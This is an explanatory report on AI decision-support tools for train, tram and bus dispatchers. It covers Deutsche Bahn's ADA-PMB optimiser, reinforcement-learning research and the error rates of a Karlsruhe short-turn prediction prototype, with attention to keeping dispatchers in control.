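# AI Decision Support in Public Transport Control Centres: Safety, Trust and Human Override

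## How control centres handle disruptions

A public transport control centre is the room from which an operator monitors its trains, trams or buses and intervenes when they run late or cannot run at all. Dispatchers there decide which services to hold, divert, turn back or cancel. They have mostly relied on experience and communicated by radio or telephone. Railways and city operators are now trying out software that reads live traffic data and recommends what dispatchers should do. The software uses machine learning, mathematical optimisation or, often, both, and the industry calls all of it AI. A bad recommendation can strand passengers or spread a delay across a network, so it matters who checks the recommendations, what equipment prevents a mistaken click from causing a collision, and whether a busy dispatcher can still reject a recommendation.

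### Who does what

On a railway, the signaller sets the routes for trains in a small area and is responsible for their safe movement. The dispatcher watches a longer corridor or a whole network and coordinates the signallers along it. At DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that manages rail infrastructure in Germany, dispatchers and signallers usually talk by telephone, so each change of plan requires a call (Zieger and Richta, 2025, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*). The division of roles varies by country, and in the United States train dispatchers also authorise movements.

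Train companies have their own dispatchers, who look after vehicles, crews and connections, and their aims differ from those of the infrastructure manager. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes a tool for infrastructure dispatchers that is meant to improve punctuality across the network, and another for the train company that is meant to improve punctuality for its passengers. Holding a train for forty people from a late connection can serve the train company's goal but conflict with the infrastructure manager's.

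Control centres divide the work differently from city to city. For *Dynamics and Processes in Operations Control Centers in Urban Public Transport*, Bachmann, Briem and colleagues interviewed managers and sat beside dispatchers in five cities in Germany and Singapore. Between four and about thirty dispatchers coordinated 150 to 3,000 vehicles at peak times. General dispatchers watch the traffic and talk to drivers. A staff dispatcher finds replacement drivers, a passenger-information dispatcher writes messages for travellers, and some centres have another dispatcher for the depot. Transport wardens go to the scene of a disruption. In small centres, one person does several of these jobs. In *Analyse von Störungen und Dispositionen im ÖPNV*, Briem (2022) found four dispatchers on duty in Karlsruhe at peak times for about 200 trams and 60 buses. Two talked to drivers, one ran a depot and one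 informed passengers.

Control centres' main tool is a computer-aided control system, which German operators call an ITCS (intermodal transport control system). It compares each vehicle's position with the timetable, marks early and late runs by colour, and has the radio built in.

### The measures

Dispatchers have a fairly small stock of measures, and rail leaves them fewer than road.

| Measure | What it means | What it costs or requires |
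|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep a vehicle at a stop to even out the gaps or to wait for a connection | People on board lose time |
| Reorder | Let one train go ahead of another, for example by an overtaking | A place where one train can pass the other |
| Reroute | Send vehicles round the blockage | Skipped stops; for trams, a second route with track and points |
| Short turn | End a trip before its terminus and send the vehicle back | Passengers have to change; a tram needs somewhere to turn |
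| Cancel | Drop a trip | A gap, and a fuller vehicle after it |
| Replacement bus | Carry rail passengers past a closed section by road | Less room per vehicle; passengers have to find the stop |

Controllers use both holding and short turns to break up bunching. A late tram has more people to pick up at each stop, which delays it further, while the tram behind has fewer and catches up until the two run together. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) uses a simple holding rule for buses as its baseline. A bus is held only if the gap behind it is longer than the gap ahead, and then for half the difference. A bus with a four-minute gap ahead and a ten-minute gap behind waits three minutes, which makes both gaps seven minutes.

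Most measures shift the problem to another part of the network. One Karlsruhe dispatcher told Briem that if every line took the same diversion through a single-track section, trams would queue back for several stops. Another remembered a day when the trams could not reach the main station and the control centre sent them all by another route, where the power supply failed from overload.

### A tram line blocked at 17:10

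The case that follows is invented, clock times included, but the procedure is the one that Bachmann and colleagues and Briem recorded.

At 17:10 a car turns across the tracks in front of a tram. The tram hits it, and the wreck blocks both directions. The tram driver sends an accident call from the onboard computer. There are four call signals (assault, accident, missing relief driver, and a general wish to talk), so the dispatcher already has some idea of what has happened when answering. The driver gives the line, run and location. The dispatcher first asks about injuries. Two people are hurt, so the dispatcher calls an ambulance, and a colleague who has been listening in calls the police and sends a transport warden.

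By 17:14 the discussion has turned to whether the driver is fit to continue and whether the tram can still carry passengers, or at least move under its own power, perhaps to a nearby siding. The driver is not fit to continue and the tram cannot move by itself, so the staff dispatcher looks for a relief driver and the workshop sends a recovery vehicle. Other trams keep arriving. The dispatcher tells their drivers to stop before the last set of points ahead of the accident and call in, because a tram that has passed those points has no way out.

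The dispatcher then has to guess how long the blockage will last, because nearly everything else depends on it. Dispatchers go by the kind of event, since an accident with injuries lasts much longer than a fault that the driver can clear. They also rely on reports from people at the scene. A driver in shock may give a muddled account, which is one reason for sending the warden, who can ask the police on the spot. At 17:20 the warden reports, and the dispatcher plans for a 45-minute blockage. The trams could have waited if the blockage had been expected to last only ten minutes.

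The dispatcher first looks for a detour that leaves the normal route as late as possible and rejoins it as early as possible. Buses can usually take a side street, but the only parallel tram track in this part of the city is already full. So at 17:22 the dispatcher splits the line. Trams turn back on both sides of the accident, and replacement buses run between the two ends. The dispatcher also has to check that drivers stay within the legal limit on driving hours, even where a longer shift would help passengers, and that no driver due to take over a tram is waiting at a stop it no longer reaches.

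Drivers learn of the plan by radio, and Bachmann and colleagues saw several measures carried out late or not at all because dispatcher and driver had misunderstood each other. The passenger-information dispatcher learns the plan by listening to the control room and watching the ITCS, then puts it on the displays, the website, the app and social media. Passengers can learn of a change only after somebody has entered it, often by hand. Railways have the same problem. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bahn setzt auf KI für schnellere Infos bei Verspätungen* (July 2026) reported that Deutsche Bahn is turning to AI for faster information on delays and platform changes.

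At 18:05 the warden reports the track clear, but trams are still in the wrong order and some drivers are close to the end of their hours. The dispatcher now uses short turns to bring some late trams back to their place in the timetable. But if an outer branch has gone without service for a long time, Karlsruhe dispatchers would rather send a tram to the end of it and accept the delay. They may also give up the timetable for a while and keep only the spacing between trams. If every tram on a ten-minute service runs exactly ten minutes late, people at the stop notice nothing. The replacement buses run a little longer for passengers who are waiting out of sight of the tram stop. By 18:40 the line is back on schedule, and the dispatcher writes up the incident and the measures taken.

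Dispatchers handle disruptions almost entirely from memory. Control centres have manuals, and some operators set a standard plan for each part of the network so that drivers and passengers learn what to expect. The drawback is that trams turn back even when a few could have got through. But Briem found that dispatchers have no time to look anything up in the first phase of a disruption, whichever system they work under. They will probably not read a decision support tool either if it needs more attention than a catalogue.

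### Two layers

Dispatching determines how well the service runs, while a separate layer of equipment and operating rules keeps vehicles apart. That layer, rather than any of the dispatcher's choices at 17:22, kept two trams from colliding.

The central piece of equipment on a railway is the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes from being set, whether a person or a computer requests them. Suppose a fast train running three minutes late catches up with a slow one that is on time. If the dispatcher picks the wrong order, both may lose time. The signaller still has to request each route, and the interlocking will not assign the same piece of track to both trains at once. However, this protection does not stop every kind of bad advice.

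Rules cover much of what the equipment does not. When a driver has to do something that the signals do not show, such as slowing down for a damaged stretch of track, the signaller issues a formal order. According to DB InfraGO (2026), staff issued 49 per cent of these orders digitally in April 2026 and the rest on written forms. In one case with several speed restrictions, the digital procedure took two to three minutes per train and the forms about ten. This safety work also takes up time during a disruption, and choosing a better measure does not shorten it.

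Street-running trams and buses have far less protective equipment. A tram in traffic mostly runs on sight, meaning its driver watches the track and brakes for the tram ahead as for any other obstacle. A bus has no interlocking, so if a dispatcher or a tool diverts a double-decker towards a low bridge, only the driver and the operator's route rules can stop it. These services are also disrupted the most. Briem found that buses in mixed traffic suffer more disruptions than trams on their own track bed, and that a tram whose rails lie in the roadway is about as exposed to disruption as a bus.

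### From showing to acting

Tools differ in how much they do before a person steps in, and the most limited only show the situation. Dubai's bus control centre, for example, has dashboards that analyse early departures and predict trip cancellations, according to Emirates 24|7's *RTA deploys AI to enhance real-time bus operations, efficiency* (June 2026). Deciding how to respond to a predicted cancellation is a separate step.

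A recommending tool proposes a measure, and staff decide whether to use it and carry it out. The system that Rodriguez and colleagues tried on two Chicago bus routes in 2022 and 2023 suggested holding times to supervisors, who instructed the drivers. ADA-PMB, the assistant that DB InfraGO is piloting, currently shows its proposals in a separate window. The dispatcher reads a proposal, finds the trains on the main screen and phones the signaller if the proposal seems sound. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that good proposals go unused because of this process, especially under heavy stress, when the tool should help most.

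In other designs, the dispatcher's acceptance triggers the measure. *AI support for dispatchers*, by the control-system maker INIT, describes a Karlsruhe prototype with a planned link to the ITCS that would work this way. INIT says dispatchers remain in full control, which is formally true, but triggering the measure directly also removes a conversation in which somebody else might have objected. The plan for ADA-PMB keeps a second check, because accepted proposals go to the screen of a signaller, who can still reject them.

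Fully autonomous tools are still at the research stage. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) studies fully automated rescheduling. It assumes that staff and vehicles never run short, and it prioritises getting trains to their destinations without deadlock over reducing total delay. In *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026), trains work out strategies with their neighbours and the control centre merges the results. The paper reports no known convincing application of such a system so far, and it describes today's dispatchers as choosing measures with very limited support. City transport is not much more advanced. Rodriguez and colleagues found no transport authority outside Stockholm and Santiago that reported relying on real-time tools to keep vehicles evenly spaced.

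### Why operators want help

The railways' main reason for wanting computer support is dense traffic. The Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), which brought together the German federal and state governments, regulators, train companies and unions, reported that capacity has in many places not kept up with demand. Important lines and junctions are overloaded, and overdue repairs add many construction sites. On a full line the timetable has little slack, so one late train delays the next. The dispatcher then faces many conflicts at once, and solving one may require a chain of further changes. A person can judge a single overtaking well, but twenty that depend on one another are much harder, and the argument for a computer seems strongest in such cases.

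Control centres also face staff shortages. INIT expects waves of retirements to leave them short of experienced people, and Richta (2025), presenting ADA-PMB for DB InfraGO, counts dispatchers among the staff groups already in short supply. Retiring staff take with them knowledge that is hard to write down. One experienced Karlsruhe dispatcher told Briem that he or she keeps an ordinary online traffic map open. When it shows a jam on the motorway towards Stuttgart, the dispatcher expects the city's southern bypass to fill up soon and asks the bus drivers there about the traffic. Less experienced colleagues tend to react later. Operators also hope for consistency because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, two supervisors in similar circumstances can produce very different results.

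Tram dispatchers may need other kinds of help more than they need recommendations. In the 17:10 case, choosing a measure took perhaps two minutes, and calls took up most of the remaining time. Bachmann and colleagues propose automating some of those calls. The tram could send its position straight to the ambulance service, the driver could enter the number of injured on a touchscreen, and software could find the nearest free warden. Dispatchers would then have more time to think about the measures.

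## How the tools compute a recommendation

Some dispatching tools follow rules that people wrote. Others search for the best plan mathematically, learn by trial and error in a simulator, or use a language model to read reports and procedures. Tools can also learn from dispatchers' past decisions, as a prototype in Karlsruhe does. The method matters when a tool needs approval, because assessors can't check a neural network by reading it, as they can with a written rule, and have to rely on testing.

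ADA-PMB uses mathematical optimisation at its core, supplemented by rules and machine learning. DB InfraGO first tried it in live operation on the Berlin S-Bahn in 2020. Its developers have described how it works step by step, from the incoming data to the message on the dispatcher's screen.

### From live data to a set of choices

ADA-PMB starts each run by loading data from DB InfraGO's operations centres. The data describe the track in detail, down to the position of each signal and stopping place, and list closed or restricted sections. They also include the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. Most of the data come from the existing dispatching system. Timetable planners can add maintenance closures and regional control centres can add late changes, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence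 to support train dispatchers* (2025).

The program then takes a snapshot of the situation and drops everything outside its area and time horizon. Zieger and Richta say that looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough, because so much changes after that. Single-track lines with widely spaced passing places need a longer horizon. DB InfraGO chose 30 minutes for the Munich S-Bahn, according to a presentation of the pilots (Richta, 2025).

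For every train in the snapshot, the program works out the possible routes, which routes exclude one another, and the possible speeds. A train may pass a signal at full speed or stop there and accelerate again, and the model must allow for both at every main signal. In Zieger and Richta's example, even a single stretch between two main signals has ten possible speed profiles.

The order of the trains adds more combinations. If twenty pairs of trains meet and either train in each pair could go first, there are 2²⁰ possible orders, or just over a million, without counting choices of route or speed. There isn't time to try them all, so ADA-PMB gives its solver (the program that searches for the best plan) hints about where to look.

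Some hints come from heuristics, or rules of thumb. One calculates the minimum time a train needs between two points. Another looks for parts of the previous run's plan that still fit, since traffic rarely changes completely between runs. For trains without a usable earlier plan, a machine-learning model predicts a speed profile. DB trained it on past traffic situations and the optimiser's plans for them, so it imitates the optimiser rather than the dispatchers. Richta puts the performance gain at up to about 10 per cent. DB also tried predicting which trains should swap places. *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit* (Richta, 2023) still showed this prediction as part of the process for models with more than 40,000 variables, but by 2025 DB had found no significant gain from it and was not using it.

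The solver can ignore a hint from the machine-learning model, and any plan it produces must still satisfy every constraint. A bad prediction wastes time and may make the run miss its deadline, but it cannot lead to a plan that breaks those constraints. This makes machine learning much easier to approve for giving hints than for use at the end of the process, where its output would go straight to the dispatcher.

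### Which plan counts as best

ADA-PMB uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which some unknowns are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether one train goes ahead of another, and others, such as times, can take any value. The constraints require trains to make their booked stops, take at least the minimum running time, and use each piece of track one at a time.

The solver also needs a number by which to compare plans. In ADA-PMB this is the total delay at passenger stops, adjusted for the priority of each train. In its simplest form, the number to minimise is

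D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the delay of train *i* in minutes and wᵢ is the weight given to that train.

Take again the fast train running three minutes late behind a punctual slow one, which is Zieger and Richta's own illustration. Suppose that the fast train will be eight minutes late if it stays behind. If the slow train lets it pass, the fast train stays three minutes late and the slow one loses four. (These later delays are invented.)

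| Plan | Fast train's delay | Slow train's delay | Total with equal weights | Total with weight 1.5 on the slow train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow train stays in front | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast train overtakes | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

With equal weights, the fast train should overtake. With a weight of 1.5 on the slow train, the weighted total for overtaking is 3 + 1.5 × 4 = 9, and the slow train should stay in front. The two plans tie at a weight of 1.25.

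The situation on the track is the same in the last two columns. The recommendation changes because somebody gave more weight to a minute of delay on the slow train, perhaps because it is fuller. Mathematics can't determine whether that weight is right, but it is visible in the model, so a regulator can ask who chose it and why.

The result is just as sensitive to the forecast, and a two-minute error in predicting one train can reverse it. If letting the fast train pass delays the slow one by six minutes instead of four, the total for overtaking rises to 9 even with equal weights, making overtaking the worse plan.

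Other trains can also change the answer. If a third train needs the track where the slow train is waiting and loses three minutes, overtaking now causes 10 minutes of delay in total. Most heuristics settle conflicts between two trains at a time, for example in order of time or severity, so they might choose the overtaking and only then detect the new conflict. According to Richta's 2023 presentation, the main advantage of ADA-PMB is that it considers all trains in its area at once. Its plan contains no follow-on conflicts within that area.

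### The optimality gap

The solver uses a procedure called branch and bound to avoid examining every plan. It splits the possible plans into groups, such as those in which the fast train overtakes and those in which it does not. For each group it calculates a total that no plan in the group can beat, typically by letting a yes-or-no decision take a value in between. If that total is worse than the total of a complete plan found elsewhere, the solver discards the whole group.

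At any moment, the solver therefore has two figures, the total for the best plan found so far and a lower bound that no plan can beat. Suppose the best plan has 110 minutes of weighted delay and the lower bound is 100. The optimality gap is

(110 − 100) / 110 = 9.1%

The best possible plan lies between 100 and 110 minutes. ADA-PMB runs the solver for 60 seconds and uses the result only if the gap is at most 10 per cent, so it accepts the 110-minute plan. It would discard a 112-minute plan with the same bound, because the gap would be 10.7 per cent. That plan might still be the best possible, because a large gap can also mean that the solver has not had time to prove how good its plan is.

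The time limit restricts how much of the network one copy of ADA-PMB can cover, because the computing effort rises faster than the size of the problem. Zieger and Richta's example of a target for choosing the area is that at least 90 per cent of runs at peak times should finish with a gap of 10 per cent or less. With one run a minute, a three-hour peak could include 18 runs without a usable result and still meet this target. Those runs would probably cluster in the minutes with the most conflicts, which are likely to be the hardest to solve and are also when the dispatcher has most to do. An assessor should therefore check how often the tool gives no usable result during serious disruptions, as well as over the whole peak.

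The gap also applies to the whole plan, not to each recommendation in it. In the overtaking example, the right order saved one minute. A plan with 110 minutes of delay and a gap of ten minutes could have those two trains in the wrong order and still meet the 10 per cent limit. The limit rules out a poor overall plan, but it gives little reassurance to a dispatcher who doubts one particular overtaking.

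The gap measures a plan's quality only within the model. ADA-PMB does not check whether two planned journeys need the same vehicle or crew, partly because it lacks the data, so a provably optimal plan could leave the next train without a driver. Wrong data can also make a plan unworkable. If nobody has entered a track closure, the solver may route trains over the closed track and report a gap of zero. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, writes that wrong or incomplete data lead almost inevitably to wrong results, and that automatic checks can usually catch only part of the problem. Staff enter much of the data by hand, and in older systems they sometimes use a field for something other than its documented purpose.

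### Back to the moving trains

The snapshot is out of date by the time the solver finishes, since a train travelling at 160 km/h covers about 2.7 kilometres in a minute. ADA-PMB therefore compares the plan with the current state of the track and the trains, and tries to reproduce the recommended speeds, arrivals and departures from that state. This check can detect a train that has lost time since the snapshot, but not a closure that nobody entered into the system.

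Finally, the program turns the plan into recommendations. It may suggest changing the order of two trains at an overtaking, a junction or a passing place on a single line, or moving a train to another track. The dispatcher sees which trains are involved, where they are, and how much time is left to act. Because new recommendations arrive every minute, a close decision such as 7 against 8 could in principle reverse from one minute to the next as the trains move.

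Larger regions need several copies of ADA-PMB, each covering its own area, and the copies have to exchange results. Zieger and Richta describe two neighbouring areas on a line where one train will overtake another in the first area. Until the copy for the second area receives the new order, it plans for the old one and makes an oncoming train wait a long time for both trains. Once it has the new order, it can plan a much shorter wait.

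However, information travels only in the direction of the trains, so the second area cannot send back a request for the trains to come in a different order. The two areas also calculate at different times, so it may take several calculation runs for their plans to agree. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that the result is not necessarily the best for both areas together, and there is no optimality gap for the two combined.

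### Why DB InfraGO did not rely on learning alone

DB InfraGO did not train a model to produce the whole plan, and Zieger and Richta give three reasons against doing so. Developers find it hard to explain why a learned model chose a particular solution, and hard to prove how close that solution is to the best one. DB InfraGO also has a legal duty not to discriminate between train companies, including those that compete with Deutsche Bahn's own.

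The argument about explanation is weaker than it looks, because nobody can follow a solver's search through tens of thousands of variables either. But people can read the objective and the constraints. An assessor can also force the slow train to stay in front, run the solver again and compare the totals. A dispatcher could use the result, such as "overtaking saves one minute", as a short explanation. Assessors can't make this comparison with a learned model unless somebody adds a simulator or a solver to it.

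The argument about proof is stronger, but it does not rule out learning entirely. A lower bound applies to every plan for the same problem, however the plan was produced. Developers could use a learned model to propose a plan and an optimiser to calculate the bound, after the event if necessary. With learning alone, DB InfraGO would lose the proof during operation, before the dispatcher sees the recommendation.

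Equal treatment of train operators seems to have mattered most. The first part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) reports that the explicit objective and constraints allowed DB to disclose the method to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for rail access. The regulator can see whether a train's owner appears in the formula. According to Railway Gazette International, it also carries out rigorous checks for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains. Those checks would be necessary even if the formula ignored ownership, because a company that mostly runs slow trains with low weights in the formula could still lose time repeatedly. Only data on whose trains actually waited would show this.

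### Written rules

The simplest alternative is to write down what to do. DB InfraGO's *Regionale Zusätze Ril 420 Teil 1*, the Berlin operations centre's supplement to the dispatching rulebook, lists scenarios with dispatching plans agreed in advance. It also lists sections of line where trains are limited to 80 km/h during a storm warning. The supplement applies to train companies as well as DB InfraGO's own staff.

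An assessor can read such a rule, test each condition and predict what a program will do with it. Rules allow this more fully than any other method. They need little computing and may need little data. For example, the bus-holding rule that splits the difference between two gaps needs only the gaps. A written plan may well be better than a solver for a blockage that occurs often and has one or two sensible responses.

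Rules become less useful when disruptions overlap, because two plans that are each sensible can send their trains to the same platform. Rules are also specific to the line they were written for. Toyama, Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Railway Traffic Management Systems by Machine Learning*, describe the experience of Hitachi, which has supplied traffic control systems to Japanese railways since the 1970s. They consider programming controllers' knowledge as explicit rules to be workable, and reliable in the short term, but a line with different practices needs a new program.

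In Hitachi's system, a model trained on controllers' past actions proposes a recovery plan, and the older rule-based software checks it. If the plan breaks a rule, the system calculates again. In a trial with timetable and track data from Sydney's T4 line, it planned the recovery from a two-hour interruption in about ten seconds. The trial used a simplified set-up and its report comes from the vendor, so it is modest evidence of the plans' quality. The design is still attractive because the assessor does not have to understand the model to verify that no plan breaks the rules. However, the rules do not guarantee a good plan, since one that holds every train for an hour might satisfy them all.

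### Learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a simulated railway, receives a score for the result, and gradually learns which actions raise the score. It does not need records of past decisions, and it can train thousands of times on disruptions that have never happened, without delaying anyone. Most of the computing is done during training, so the trained agent can respond quickly. This speed is its main attraction for networks too large to optimise in 60 seconds.

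*Wie kann die KI helfen, bessere Dispositionsentscheidungen zu treffen?* (Thiele, Carl and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment at Deutsche Bahn. It simulated a simplified junction on the Stuttgart S-Bahn, with twice as many trains coming from one direction as from the other. A learning agent decided which side could go next, knowing only which sections of track were occupied, and was scored on the average speed of all trains. Serving trains in order of arrival produced an average of about 7.6 metres per second and a queue on the busier branch. After about 50 simulated runs, the agent had learned to favour that branch and achieved a higher average speed.

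A person could have written that rule in a minute, and the experiment, which was meant only as a test of feasibility, left out passengers, the timetable and the weather. The score still matters, because an average speed does not distinguish between ten trains that each lose a little time and one that loses a lot. Choosing a reward is like choosing the weights in an optimiser, but the reward affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through training. An assessor who reads the reward still has to test how the trained agent behaves.

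Much of the current research uses Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move across a grid of track cells. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, by staff at SBB (the Swiss federal railway), the company enliteAI and the Flatland Association, trained separate models for two decisions: when a waiting train may enter the network, and which route a train takes at the switches. A train enters only once but passes many switches, and departures made up fewer than 15 per cent of the forward moves in the paper's analysis. A single model for both decisions therefore has few departures to learn from, even though the departure decision does most to prevent congestion.

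*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* tested the pair on 7 to 80 trains, with 50 random variations. Nearly twice as many trains reached their destinations as with simpler heuristics and a single learned model, and fewer than 5 per cent ended in deadlock, unable to move for the rest of the run. The agent also learned to delay or cancel trains when the network was too full.

The method is not yet ready for use in a control centre. In the tests, communication between trains never failed, and all trains ran at the same speed, which made the traffic denser but removed the problem of a fast train stuck behind a slow one. The paper notes that reinforcement learning has often performed worse than conventional optimisation. The new method beat simple heuristics, but this does not show that it would beat a solver like ADA-PMB's.

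Reinforcement learning has nevertheless reached working control centres. Richta reports that DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, uses a tool called KI Dispo in Stuttgart and Munich. It was trained in simulation and suggests actions to the company's own dispatchers. A train company mostly arranges its own trains, so the duty to treat competitors equally affects it less. Deutsche Bahn says that the simulator is also used after training, to show the dispatcher the effect of an action up to an hour ahead. An assessor can later compare that forecast with what happened, even without understanding how the tool chose the action.

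Deutsche Bahn also plans to use more machine learning on the infrastructure side, despite the choice it made for ADA-PMB. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents a model trained by reinforcement learning that generates detailed schedules. The programme intends to start operating its new traffic management system in Stuttgart from 2029, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Capacity and Traffic Management System*. The questions of proof and equal treatment will arise again there, in a system that is also linked to automated driving.

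The Flatland work belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for railways, power grids and air traffic control. One of the project's ideas, giving operators several plans instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, would suit any of these methods. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in use in a power-grid control room that lists the advantages and disadvantages of each plan. A train dispatcher could see both orders, with totals of 7 and 8, and would know that the decision was close, which they would not see from a single instruction to overtake. However, comparing plans takes time, and GridOptions works up to a day ahead, while ADA-PMB's dispatcher may have minutes.

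### Language models in the control room

Language models, unlike solvers, can work with unstructured text. A warden's message might read, "Car is off the rails, police still measuring, maybe another twenty minutes, only towards the station." A language model could extract the direction, the cause and the expected duration, and pass them on once the dispatcher has confirmed them. It could also find the relevant paragraph in a manual that dispatchers have no time to open.

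Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, say that before acting in such a case, someone should check whether critical facts are missing, whether the proposed response follows the procedures, whether the necessary people and vehicles are available, and whether the person in charge has approved it. An assessor can test all of this from the output, without looking inside the model. But a wrong direction of travel in a fluent summary is harder to notice than an empty field on a form.

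The survey covers publications on road traffic and urban transit up to August 2026. It shows that this work is at an early stage, with almost all the published evidence coming from outside live operation. Of 127 reports, 97 described tests on stored data or in simulation, 26 described a working illustration without any measured comparison, and three described concepts. Only one reported a live trial, which was a limited, supervised test of a system called Traffic-R1, and none documented sustained routine use. The search used a single index and English terms and left out mainline rail, so control rooms may already be using assistants that the survey missed.

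Deutsche Bahn has been testing a language model called BahnGPT since November 2024. Richta found in 2025 that it worked well for general text and code, but that railway-specific tasks were harder because training data was lacking. She sees promise in combining such models with the company's digital rulebook, so that the model retrieves the relevant passages before answering. The dispatcher could then check the answer against the original wording. She considers any invented answer unacceptable in safety-critical use, and expects the nearer benefit to be faster access to the rules for other work.

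Deutsche Bahn and the French railway SNCF developed a tool that translates between drivers and signallers on cross-border services. Speech recognition turns what they say into text. Fixed rules then translate the standard phrases that safe working depends on, and machine learning translates the rest. An assessor can check the standard phrases one by one, but the speech recognition still needs testing with real voices and radio noise.

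## Learning from past dispatch decisions in Karlsruhe

The Karlsruhe prototype came out of KARL, a publicly funded research project on AI at work, led by the Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences. INIT worked on it with the university and the data-science company lavrio.solutions, aiming to help new and substitute dispatchers with software trained on past dispatching decisions. As of 2023, the prototype was not good enough to use. *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Entscheidungsunterstützung in Leitstellen des Personennahverkehrs* (Kopp, Weitemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports its error rates and explains what went wrong. The paper's co-authors include staff of both companies, so the criticism comes from people who built the tool.

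### What the model had to predict

The prototype covered only one measure, the short turn. Dispatchers order short turns fairly often, mostly when a line has built up large delays, and both the delays and the short turns are easy to find in the control system's records. The developers chose this measure because it was comparatively simple and had the best data; diversions would probably have been harder.

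The Karlsruhe study used supervised learning, in which a program receives many past cases with the right answers and looks for patterns that connect the two. Each case was one trip at one stop, and the "right answer" was whether a dispatcher had ordered a short turn there. The model therefore learned to predict what a dispatcher would do, which may differ from what would have been best for passengers.

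The data covered two and a half years. Each row gave the date, time, stop, line and trip, the current delay, and the gap to the next trip on the same line. The developers later added the number of stops already served and the distances to both ends of the line, because dispatchers had told them it matters how far a passenger can still travel on the tram. They also split the date into weekday, day and month. After they narrowed the data to lines and stops with past short turns, more than ten million rows remained, compared with only a few thousand relevant dispatching measures.

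A row left out much of what a dispatcher knows, such as how full the tram was. In the invented accident at 17:10, it would have shown a tram's growing delay, but not the wreck or the warden's estimate of 45 minutes.

Kopp and colleagues compared seven standard algorithms. In the table, precision is the share of suggested short turns that dispatchers had ordered, recall is the share of ordered short turns that the model found, and accuracy is the share of all rows that the model classified correctly.

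| Algorithm | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| K nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| TabNet (a neural network) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| LightGBM | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The team chose LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The other six models worked only after the developers had removed some of the ordinary trips from the training set. LightGBM did not need this and trained much faster, in some configurations more than 100 times as fast as a neural network. But its precision was 0.03, so 97 of every 100 short turns it suggested were ones no dispatcher had ordered. Its recall was 0.48, so it missed about half of the short turns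 that dispatchers did order.

### Why 99 per cent accuracy meant so little

Suppose ten million rows contained 3,000 short turns, which is about the right order of magnitude. A program that never suggested a short turn would be wrong in only those 3,000 rows, so it would be 99.97 per cent accurate despite being useless.

Kopp and colleagues therefore relied on the confusion matrix, a table that counts correct suggestions, false alarms, missed short turns and ordinary trips correctly left alone. People outside machine learning also found it easier to follow than the usual scores. The paper contains two such tables, one for each configuration of the model, with counts scaled to one correct suggestion. One configuration, called the frequent-alarm model here, suggested short turns often. The other, called the rare-alarm model, hardly ever did. The percentages are calculated from the published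 counts.

| For each correct suggestion | Frequent-alarm model | Rare-alarm model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | more than 50 | 0.4 |
| Missed short turns | 2.5 | more than 30 |
| Ordinary trips correctly left alone | more than 40,000 | more than 100,000 |
| Precision | just under 2% | 71% |
| Recall | 29% | about 3% |
| Accuracy | 99.87% | 99.97% |
| Accuracy if the tool never suggested anything | 99.99% | 99.97% |

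For the frequent-alarm model, taking the lower limits as exact,

precision = 1 / (1 + 50) = 2.0%

recall = 1 / (1 + 2.5) = 28.6%

For the rare-alarm model, the same formulas give 1 / 1.4 = 71.4% and 1 / 31 = 3.2%.

The frequent-alarm model makes 52.5 errors for each correct suggestion (50 false alarms and 2.5 misses). On the same trips, a tool that never advised a short turn would make only 3.5 errors, all of them misses. Its accuracy would be 99.99 per cent (40,050 / 40,053.5), against 99.87 per cent (40,001 / 40,053.5) for the model. Whatever the exact counts, never suggesting anything is more accurate whenever false alarms outnumber correct suggestions. The rare-alarm model does very slightly better than a tool that makes no suggestions, with 30.4 errors against 31.

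LightGBM's precision of 0.03 and recall of 0.48 match neither matrix. They may come from a third configuration, although the paper does not say so. A precision of 0.03 means about 32 false alarms for each correct suggestion.

Dispatchers ordered 3,000 short turns in two and a half years, or a little over three a day. The frequent-alarm model would detect about one of these a day and raise nearly 50 false alarms. The rare-alarm model would make one correct suggestion every nine or ten days, so a dispatcher might well forget about it.

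Much of the trouble comes from how rare short turns are, since ordinary trips outnumbered them by more than 10,000 to one. The frequent-alarm model wrongly flagged only about one ordinary trip in 800, which would be a good result in many other tasks, but here it produced far more false alarms than correct suggestions.

The counting method may make the model look somewhat worse than it was. The paper describes the matrices in terms of trips, but the data had a row for every stop. If the matrices count rows, a suggestion made one stop before the dispatcher acted would count as both a false alarm and a miss, even though a dispatcher would have found it useful. A fairer test would accept any suggestion made within a few minutes of the order. This would probably improve the figures, but timing alone is unlikely to explain 50 false alarms.

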